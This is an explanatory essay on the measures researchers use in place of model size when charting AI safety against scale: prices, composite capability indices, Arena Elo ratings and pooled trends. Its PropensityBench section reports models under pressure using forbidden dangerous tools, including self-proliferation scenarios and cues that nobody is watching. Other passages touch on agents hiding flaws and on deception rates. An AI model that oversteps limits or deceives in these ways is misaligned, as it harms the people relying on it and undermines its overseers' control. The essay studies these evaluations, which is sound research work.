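On a safety chart, this can produce a trend even when size has no effect. Suppose a developer sells a large model for $30 and a small one for $3 in 2024, then replaces them in 2025 with models of the same sizes for $10 and $1. Both 2024 models give harmful answers to 20% of test questions, and both 2025 models give them to 10%, thanks to better safety training. Within each year, the two models are equally safe. But a line fitted to all four points shows the rate of harmful answers rising by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in price, because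 the newer models are cheaper and safer.

Comparing only models sold at the same time avoids this. Researchers who need a longer period can include the date in the regression, but they also have to record when each price applied. Gundlach and colleagues treat every price change as a separate data point, so one model can appear several times in their data. That is sensible in a study of prices, but in a safety chart the repeated points would add no new information about how the model behaves.

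### Price per token and price per task

A list price gives the cost of one token, but models use very different numbers of tokens to do the same work. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives a short answer, and the customer usually pays for them. VentureBeat (2025) reports that, just after the o3 price cut, the testing company Artificial Analysis paid $342 to run its full set of benchmarks on Claude Sonnet 4, $390 on o3 and $971 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

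Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest list price of the three, at $15 per million output tokens, but was the cheapest to test. Gemini 2.5 Pro started at $10 and o3 cost $8. Claude Sonnet 4 would therefore be on the far right of a safety chart if the horizontal axis showed price per token, and on the far left if it showed price per task.

Which model is more expensive can depend on whether you compare input or output prices. In June 2025, o3 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and $10 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. So o3 was more expensive by input price, and Gemini by output price. With three input tokens for every output token, their average prices were nearly the same, at $3.50 and $3.44 per million tokens.

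Price per task better reflects what customers pay, but it is no better as a measure of model size. It depends on the task and rises with the length of the model's reasoning, which users can often change. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that GPT-5 cost $0.51 per task on one version of ARC Prize's puzzles and $0.73 on a harder one. Grok 4 cost about $1 on the first and $2 to $4 on the second, so the ratio between two models' costs also changes with the test.

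### Ordering one developer's models

Price is most useful for ranking the models that one developer sells at the same time. The developer is likely to run them on similar hardware, so more of the difference in price should come from the models themselves. The three Llama models fit this pattern, as does the Claude 3 family, in which Opus cost $75 per million output tokens, Sonnet $15 and Haiku $1.25. Anthropic describes Opus as the largest model of that generation, although it hasn't published any of the three sizes.

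The order of the prices is a more reliable guide to model size than the gaps between them. Opus cost five times as much as Sonnet but may not have had five times as many parameters, since Anthropic may have charged a higher markup on its flagship. A researcher can allow for this by using each model's price rank in the range instead of its price in dollars.

Ranking models by price can also put them in the wrong order of size. On the day OpenAI cut the price of o3, it released o3-pro at $20 for input and $80 for output, ten times o3's new price. *OpenAI debuts o3-pro* says that o3-pro uses more tokens to work on a problem, and notes that OpenAI disclosed nothing about its architecture. The two models may therefore be the same size, with the price difference due entirely to longer reasoning.

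The price cut also brought o3, which had cost five times as much as GPT-4.1 the day before, down to the same price as GPT-4.1. A study that ranked OpenAI's models by price could have placed o3 above GPT-4.1 one day and level with it the next. Researchers who use price should therefore report the date they looked it up and check whether their result holds with prices from both before and after the developer's most recent change.

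## What does a composite capability score measure?

A capability index has two advantages over price as a substitute for model size. A developer can't change a model's score overnight, as it can a price, and scores can, at least in principle, be compared across years. But the index measures what a model can do, which depends on much more than size. The organisations that compute these indices also revise them, so a model's score can change even when the model hasn't.

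### How Epoch AI computes its index

A simple average of benchmark scores works poorly for comparing models over several years because few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. Old benchmarks become too easy to distinguish between new models, and new ones are too hard to distinguish between old models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together.

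The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI models, with funding from Google DeepMind. They assume that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

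*C* is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI score. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. As capability increases, the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve from near 0% to near 100%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21.

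| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose capability is near its difficulty, but it barely distinguishes between models far above or far below that level, which all score close to 100% or 0%. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range.

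The same formula, solved for capability, converts a score *s* into a position on the scale:

*C* = *D* + ln( *s* / (1 − *s*) ) / *α*

Different percentages on two benchmarks can indicate the same capability. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI gives 145.4 + 0.94 / 0.21, and 59% on WeirdML gives 145.4 + 0.36 / 0.08, both of which are about 150.

Epoch AI doesn't know the difficulties and slopes in advance, so it estimates them together with the capabilities by looking for the values that best reproduce all the observed scores. Ho and colleagues estimated 255 values from 1,324 scores: a capability for each of 179 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. Those scores were less than a fifth of the 6,802 they would have had if every model had been tested on every benchmark. Old and new models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because other models were tested on both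 an easy and a hard benchmark.

The scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps between them unchanged, and so all the predictions. Doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also changes nothing. Epoch AI settles the matter by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If *S* and *G* are the raw capabilities of these two models, then

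ECI = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *S*) / (*G* − *S*)

In Ho and colleagues' results, raw capability is 1.60 for the original GPT-4, 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5. The formula gives GPT-4 an ECI of 125, close to the 125.7 in Epoch AI's early table. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a model with an ECI of 150 is not 20% more capable than one with 125.

Epoch AI also gives each score a 90% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI fixed their scores. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

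These intervals matter on a safety chart because random error in the horizontal positions tends to flatten a fitted line, making a relation look weaker than it is. A model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to get a score. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI says that it prioritizes frontier models and that its coverage of smaller ones is patchier, although the smaller models help most in separating capability from release date.

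### Higher scores without larger models

Epoch AI fits the ECI using only benchmark scores. It doesn't use parameter counts or assume any relation between capability and compute, training time, release date or developer. This is a strength, because if the ECI rises with model size, the relation isn't an artefact of the formula. But the fit also can't show whether a high score comes from a large model or a good training recipe.

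Within a family of similar models, the ECI rises with size, as it did for Llama 3.1. In Epoch AI's early table, the original LLaMA models score from 96.0 with 7 billion parameters to 111.7 with 65 billion, and the six Qwen2.5-Coder models score from 84.5 with 0.5 billion to 119.8 with 32 billion.

Across families, the order of scores does not reliably match the order of sizes. Mistral 7B came out seven months after the first LLaMA models and scores 112.0, which is 16 points above LLaMA-7B and level with LLaMA-65B. Llama 3.1 8B scores 115.6 and Falcon-180B scores 114.0. A safety researcher who inferred equal size from similar ECI scores would be wrong by a factor of nine in the first case and more than twenty in the second.

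Ho and colleagues estimated how much of the progress would have happened without additional training compute. They compared Llama models that Meta had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, then subtracted the effect of compute from the overall trend. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 raw units a year. They estimated that with training compute held constant, it would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, more than half as much, because of better algorithms and data. The uncertainty is large, with estimates from 0.1 to 0.5 units, because only three model families had enough data.

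Longer reasoning can also raise a model's score, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in the early table, GPT-5 scores slightly lower at its high reasoning setting (149.6) than at medium (150.0).

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark scores also often depend heavily on the prompt, the computation spent on answering and the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, returns their results and determines when the model stops. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but it takes other scores from outside sources that don't always use the same harness for different models.

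Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which raises the index more than it raises general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. This complicates research on scale, because the open-weight models are the ones with published sizes. If their scores are inflated, an open-weight model may be less capable than a proprietary model with the same score.

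### Revisions to the index

Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results come in, so a model's score can move slightly even if nobody has tested it again. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a new estimate of either model's raw capability can change other models' scores. Suppose that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a raw capability of 1.8, GPT-5 has 2.6 and a third model has 2.2, which puts the third model at 140. If new benchmarks raise the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.8, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the third model drops to 138, although its own results haven't changed.

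The score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two fixed values.

A change in how Epoch AI treats reasoning settings probably had a larger effect. The early table lists separate scores for several settings of the same model. According to Aigazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method*, Epoch AI now gives each model a single score based on its best results. This change could explain about half of GPT-5 mini's rise from 142.0 to 145.9, since the model already scored 144.1 at its high setting in the early table. The rest would be due to new data and refitting.

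The best-result rule can cause the two axes of a safety chart to describe different configurations of the same model. For example, a researcher may measure how often a model gives harmful answers with extended reasoning switched off, because that is cheaper, and then plot the result against an ECI score that the model reached with reasoning switched on. A score for the tested configuration would be better, if one exists.

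The Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis changes much more. It is an average of benchmark results, using weights the company chooses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions from January to November 2026, four of them from September. When the company moved to version 4.0 in January, the top scores fell from 73 points to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The company wanted a harder test that left room for improvement.

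The scores had climbed again by June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 on version 4.1. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59. Version 4.3, released in September, added harder programming tasks and a new test of office automation, and on it Claude Fable 5 scored 50 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. The changes to the test, rather than any loss of capability, lowered both scores and widened the gap between them from one point to three.

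A researcher who collects scores as models come out can easily mix versions of the composite score. Claude Fable 5 would enter the spreadsheet in June with 60 points and GPT-6 Astra in September with 53, so Astra would appear seven points less capable. On version 4.3, where both models have scores, Astra scores three points higher than Fable 5.

Even changing the grader can change a model's score. In August, Artificial Analysis began using a newer language model to mark some of the answers. The company reported that most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. To avoid this, researchers should take all their scores from one version of the index on one day, and state the version and date on the chart.

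### Safety behaviour inside the index

Mixing versions adds noise, but a more serious problem is including the behaviour that the safety researcher wants to explain in the index, because both axes then partly measure the same thing. The table shows the components of version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, which has been in use since November 2026.

| Component | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
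| AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work in a computer terminal | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoiding false answers | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | General work in a computer terminal | 10% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% |
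| HLE-Diamond | Difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office tasks across several applications | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |

Two of these components measure behaviour that many researchers would count as safety. One is the non-hallucination score, which is higher for models that avoid giving false answers. A developer can raise this score by training a model to admit when it doesn't know something, without making the model larger or more knowledgeable.

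AutomationBench-AA includes rules, called guardrails, that the model must not break. If a model breaks one, it gets no credit for that task, however much it completed. Of two equally skilled models, the one that follows rules more carefully therefore gets a higher capability score.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer retrains a model and cuts its hallucination rate from 60% to 20%. With a weight of 5%, this adds 2 points to the index. Suppose also that the model used to break a guardrail in 40% of its office tasks, while completing 70% of the objectives in them. If it now breaks none, its AutomationBench-AA score rises by 28 points, adding another 1.4 to the index. The model gains 3.4 points from better behaviour alone, slightly more than the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.3.

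When models are 30 points apart, an effect of this size hardly matters. It matters most in comparisons of leading models, which are often only a few points apart. Researchers can remove the overlap by subtracting the component and rescaling the rest. If *I* is the index and *H* is the non-hallucination score, the index without it is

(*I* − 0.05 × *H*) / 0.95

Earlier scores contain different amounts of this overlap. The index has included hallucination since version 4.0 in January 2026, with a weight of 4% in version 4.1 and 5% since version 4.2. Version 4.3 added the rule about guardrails. A chart of hallucination against the index could therefore show a stronger relation on recent versions partly because the company changed how it calculates the index.

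Refusals can also lower a capability score, as they did on Li's factual questions. A model may lose points if its provider's filter blocks a benchmark question every time Artificial Analysis submits it, though Artificial Analysis considers the effect negligible. The effect would be larger on tests that resemble harmful requests. Epoch AI, for example, publishes a separate index for cybersecurity, and a model that refuses to write attack code would probably do badly on some cybersecurity tests, however skilled it is.

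Safeguards can also make it unclear which model produced a score. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback. If Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions, the score reflects both models and doesn't correspond to a single parameter count.

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis announced a Safety Index, which combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Plotting it against the Intelligence Index is an obvious next step. The two should have little direct overlap, since the company's description of the Safety Index covers neither hallucination nor office guardrails. Measures of factual honesty, or of how often agents break rules, would overlap more with the Intelligence Index.

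### One number for many skills

A single score reduces capability to one quantity, although models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found these differences in the errors of their fit. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

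They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two combinations of scores explained most of the differences between models. One was close to general capability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding but weak vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models.

Two models with the same ECI may differ in the skill that a safety test requires. Suppose a test measures how often coding agents hide a flaw in a program. A model has to program well to hide one successfully. If a Claude model and a Gemini model both have an ECI of 145, the Claude model may hide more flaws because it programs better, even if both try equally often. A line through both developers' models on a safety chart would treat this difference as unrelated to capability.

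Ho and colleagues defend using a single number in two ways. They chose it for simplicity, because combining benchmarks in this way was largely untested and they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. They also found that it worked quite well. Their predictions accounted on average for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. However, they had fitted the model to these same scores, so predicting them is a weaker test than predicting new results.

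A comparison with time horizons is more convincing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to fit a line predicting the logarithm of time horizon from capability, then checked it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data to compare.

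Most people find abstract puzzles easy and PhD-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single score cannot reproduce both patterns, so the obvious alternative is to give each model several scores. But most models have results on only a few benchmarks, and many different sets of skills can explain those results equally well. Researchers then have to add assumptions to get a stable answer. A natural assumption is that each new release improves on the last, but the scores would then no longer be independent of release dates.

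Epoch AI's indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity are a simpler compromise. They use the same scale as the general index, so a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. A researcher who studies coding agents could use the software engineering index and check whether the safety trend changes.

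The objection matters most when comparing models from different developers, especially if their scores are close. It matters less for a broad trend from early to recent models, because the difference in general capability between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is much larger than the differences in profile. Comparisons within one developer's range are also fairly safe as long as the models have similar strengths.

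### Are equal steps really equal?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the scores can't support this claim, because the size of the steps depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. With a slope of 1, a rise in benchmark score from 27% to 50% equals one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% equals two. Other curves fit the benchmark data about as well and would give different steps.

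According to the essay itself, the choice of curve has little effect on the overall picture. Replacing ECI scores with ranks discards all information about the size of the gaps between scores, yet the ranks and scores correlate at about 0.97.

The essay's more serious concern is that benchmarks change along with the models. Benchmark designers try to distinguish between the models available at the time, and since 2024 many new benchmarks have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of recent reasoning models. According to the essay, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The faster rise of the ECI since 2024 could therefore come partly from a change in what the index measures.

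Epoch AI had looked for the acceleration in other measures and found it in METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML. The essay argues that the time horizons and the mathematics set also combine older tests with newer, steeper ones, whereas WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope. It calls this evidence "far from conclusive", and better models remain a plausible explanation for the acceleration. But the composite score and the two measures that agree with it may share a flaw, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that progress sped up.

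Epoch AI accepts part of the objection and says that other quantities people care about, such as time horizons, need not be linear in ECI. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

This is enough to change the forecast on a safety chart. Suppose three models have ECI scores of 140, 145 and 150, time horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, and deception rates of 10%, 12% and 14%. Plotted against ECI, the deception rates lie on a straight line, which predicts 16% for a model with a score of 155. If time horizons keep doubling, that model would have a horizon of 8 hours, and a straight line fitted to deception against time horizon predicts 19%. Deception also appears to level off when plotted against time horizon, because it rises by 2 percentage points over the first additional hour and by another 2 over the next two hours.

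The choice of capability score can therefore change conclusions about a trend's shape, such as whether safety improves more slowly at high capability, whether deception rises sharply above some capability threshold, or whether a straight line will continue. A claim that more capable models deceive more often is less sensitive to this choice, because it depends only on how the models rank. Researchers can test it with a rank correlation, which would be 1 in this example whether the horizontal axis shows ECI or time horizon.

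## What does an Elo rating measure?

An Elo rating is a number computed from the results of contests between two players. Chess players have Elo ratings, as do language models on the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena). Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The models' ratings therefore depend on people's preferences rather than the benchmark scores used in a capability index. This gives them an unusual weakness as a substitute for model size, because anything that pleases or annoys voters, including a refusal, can change them.

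### From votes to ratings

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that the site began with the original Elo system and later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates every model's strength from its wins and losses against the others. People still call the results Elo ratings. If *R*_A and *R*_B are the ratings of models A and B, the predicted chance that A wins is

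P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 points means 76%. The same formula, solved for the lead, turns a win rate *P* into points:

*R*_A − *R*_B = 400 × log₁₀( *P* / (1 − *P*) )

Only differences between ratings have meaning, because the zero point is as arbitrary as the ECI's.

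Rating differences also depend on what voters ask. Suppose model A wins 80% of its coding contests against model B and 40% of its poetry contests. If half the prompts are about coding and half about poetry, A wins 60% overall and leads by 70 points. If coding grows to three quarters of the prompts, A wins 70% and leads by 147 points, even though neither model has changed.

A model's rating also depends on which other models are in the pool. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula gives A a 76% chance against C, even if the two have never met. Real preferences may not follow the formula, and then the ratings are a compromise that depends on which models met and how often. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had all but stopped appearing in contests without announcement, which makes comparisons across several years less reliable. According to Arena's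 *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site reweights votes so that unequal numbers of contests don't bias the ratings. However, reweighting can't replace the missing votes between models that never met.

### Length, formatting and taste

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 single-prompt contests from the arena. Answers that were one standard deviation longer won about 8 percentage points more often, after accounting for which models had written them. If a tie counts as half a win, that would add nearly 50 rating points to a model that would otherwise win as often as it lost. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since a longer answer can be more thorough. But a developer can also train a model to write more without making it larger or more capable.

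The site's operator publishes ratings with a correction for style. It adds differences in length and formatting (headings, bold text and lists) to the Bradley–Terry regression, which then estimates how the models would compare if their answers matched on those features. The regression doesn't correct for other features, so a friendly or flattering tone can still win votes. A safety chart should state whether its ratings include the correction, because correcting for style can change how the models rank.

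Developers can also tune a model to voters' tastes more directly. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in the arena. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the arena's operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator then added the version that Meta had released for download. A safety researcher who tested the downloadable model but used the first rating would have plotted its safety against the customized model's popularity with voters.

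### Publishing the best of many versions

Meta tested 27 private versions in the arena before it released Llama 4, according to Singh and colleagues. They argue that a developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best result gets an inflated rating. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena and had complained to the operator that one of them appeared too rarely.

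To measure the effect, they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected random error, and their intervals of about ±20 points do overlap. But a developer who can choose the highest-scoring copy still benefits from random error. If these are 95% intervals, the best of ten identical copies would score about 15 points too high on average.

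The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent results. In one passage, testing 10 versions raises the rating by about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Arena still allows developers to test several private versions, but marks a rating as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes.

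New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from choosing the version voters actually prefer. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operator called optimising models for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". That is a reasonable view of a ranking meant to measure popularity, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know about size, because a developer can raise a model's rating by choosing among versions with the same number of parameters.

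Developers can also train on data from the arena. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed training budget and raised the share of arena data from zero to 70%. The models' win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they improved little on other tasks. By the rating formula, the increase in win rate would be a gain of about 200 points. Arena disputes the comparison because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge.

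### How refusals lower a rating

Voters dislike refusals. Pasch trained a classifier to detect refusals and sort them into ethical ones, where a model declines because a request seems harmful or inappropriate, and technical ones, where it lacks the necessary information or ability. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of all responses. They won 8% of their contests, lost 51% and tied 41%, while ordinary answers won 36%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time. Technical refusals won 16% of all their contests.

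Refusals are usually short, but Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points even after accounting for length and the models involved. A correction for style would therefore leave most of the penalty in place.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, objects that Pasch makes no causal adjustment. Prompts that lead to refusals do differ from ordinary ones, but both models in a contest get the same prompt, so an unusual prompt can't by itself explain why the model that refuses loses to the one that answers.

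Safety training can lower a model's Elo rating by making it refuse more prompts. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, which puts it 70 points ahead. Its developer then adds safety training, and the model refuses 5% of prompts and loses all of those votes. It now wins 0.95 × 60% = 57% of its votes and leads by 49 points. The safety training has moved the model 21 points to the left on the horizontal axis, although its size and its skill on the other prompts have not changed.

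In the worst case, a refusal loses every vote. With Pasch's figures, a refusal earns about 0.29 of a win on average, counting a tie as half a win, so the lead falls by 11 points, to 59. If the model refuses only 2.7% of prompts, it loses about 6 points. Such losses hardly matter between models hundreds of points apart, but they can change the order of closely rated ones.

As with Li's knowledge scores, the same safety training also affects the model's refusal rate. Suppose the model goes from refusing 70% of harmful requests to refusing 90%. On a chart of refusals against Elo rating, a line through the old and new versions would show refusals falling by almost one percentage point for each additional rating point, although both versions are the same size.

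The penalty for refusing varies with the prompt. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won 11% of contests when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt as potentially harmful and 7% when it hadn't. About 70% of ethical refusals answered unflagged prompts, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. A model that refuses only clearly harmful requests should therefore lose fewer points than a model that also refuses harmless requests.

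In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to judge responses to potentially harmful questions. Giving general information without usable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. So two models that withhold the same dangerous details could lose different numbers of votes because they word their responses differently.

How users react to a refusal also depends on who they are. Kireyev compared chat logs in which a model refused a prompt with logs in which it answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, it had no clear effect. These users were chatting rather than voting, but the results suggest that an arena with different visitors would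 penalise refusals differently.

Arena voters may also penalize honesty. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that participants were more satisfied with hallucinated answers than with refusals. Explaining the refusal raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were infrequent. If arena voters react the same way, a model that declines questions it can't answer will lose votes to one that makes up answers, and a chart of honesty against Elo rating will show highly rated models as less honest than their ability alone would predict.

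These effects differ between models. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) found in arena data that proprietary models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often.

### The same rating on both axes

Researchers disagree about whether the arena rating measures safety or capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) includes it among common alignment benchmarks, because developers often describe alignment as giving people the answers they prefer. *PropensityBench* uses it as the measure of capability. Someone who took the safety measure from the first paper and the capability measure from the second would find a perfect correlation, because both measures would be the same rating.

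Ren and colleagues included the rating to test whether it measures anything distinct from capability, and they doubt that it does. Across chat models, its rank correlation was 0.62 with a general capability score and 0.62 with training compute. So the rating tends to rise with scale, measured by compute. But a correlation of 0.62 accounts for only about 38% of the variation in ranks. The rest could reflect style, refusals and anything else voters care about.

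### PropensityBench

Researchers from Scale AI, the University of Maryland and other institutions published *PropensityBench* in November 2025. It tests whether a model acting as an agent will use a forbidden, dangerous tool when the safe one doesn't work. The tools are simulated, so the model doesn't need the skill to cause real harm.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources without permission. In each scenario, the model has a task and two tools for completing it. The instructions forbid one tool and describe the damage it would do. The other is safe, but every call to it returns an error, and the model learns that the fault is in the software behind the tool.

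The model then receives up to twelve messages that put it under increasing pressure to finish. The researchers use six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the model itself, offers of power and hints that nobody is watching. They run every scenario under each kind, for a total of 5,874 tests. A test ends when the model uses the forbidden tool or has withstood all twelve messages.

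A model's PropensityScore is the percentage of tests in which it used the forbidden tool, averaged over the four domains, so a lower score is safer. The researchers also measured the score without pressure, and again under pressure after giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but keeping the warnings about its consequences.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
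|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
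| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

On average, pressure raised the score from 18.6% to 46.9%, and the harmless name raised it further to 64.2%. When the researchers asked directly, the models answered in more than 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the tool, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these scores.

The researchers then compared each model's score under pressure with its arena rating. They defined safety as 100 minus the PropensityScore and reported a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between rating and safety. (Pearson's correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line.) They concluded that general capability is "largely decoupled" from a model's propensity for unsafe behaviour.

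For these twelve models, the rating is almost useless as a linear predictor of safety, since a correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation. This is evidence against the idea that models automatically become safe as they become more popular or capable. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool more often than Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model.

But twelve models are too few to show that the two quantities are unrelated in general. If we treat the models as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.64. The data are compatible with a fairly strong relation between safety and rating in either direction, though not with a nearly perfect positive one. It would take nearly 400 independent models to distinguish a correlation of 0.10 from zero.

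The models aren't a random sample. They come from five developers, and the relationship between rating and safety seems to differ among them. Under pressure, o3 did better than o3-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The larger model in each pair probably has the higher rating, so safety probably rises with rating in the first pair and falls in the second. Such differences can cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero across all the models.

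The result also depends on the test conditions. Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the safest models without pressure but one of the least safe under pressure. The correlation of 0.10 applies only to the tests with pressure and the original tool names, so other versions of the benchmark could produce a different correlation.

The correlation is even weaker evidence about model size. The two Llama 3.1 models are the only pair from the same generation with published sizes. The 70-billion-parameter model used the forbidden tool less often than the 8-billion-parameter model in all three conditions, by 11 percentage points in the main one. One pair can't establish an effect of size, but it shows that larger models could still be safer within a family even if the correlation across all twelve models is near zero.

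## What goes wrong when models from different developers share one axis?

A trend across several developers' models can be the opposite of the trend within each developer's models. Here is an invented example with six models, each with a capability index and a safety score out of 100.

| Developer | Capability index | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 60 |
| A | 135 | 58 |
| A | 140 | 56 |
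| B | 145 | 90 |
| B | 150 | 88 |
| B | 155 | 86 |

Among each developer's own models, safety falls by 0.4 points for each additional point on the capability index. But a line fitted to all six models rises by 1.45 points per index point, with a correlation of 0.82, so anyone who saw only that line would wrongly conclude that more capable models are safer.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises because the pooled line mixes a comparison between companies with a comparison between models. Developer A's models average 135 on the index and 58 on safety, and developer B's average 150 and 88, so a line through the two averages rises by 2 points per index point. The pooled slope is a weighted average of that slope and the slope within developers:

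0.77 × 2 + 0.23 × (−0.4) ≈ 1.45
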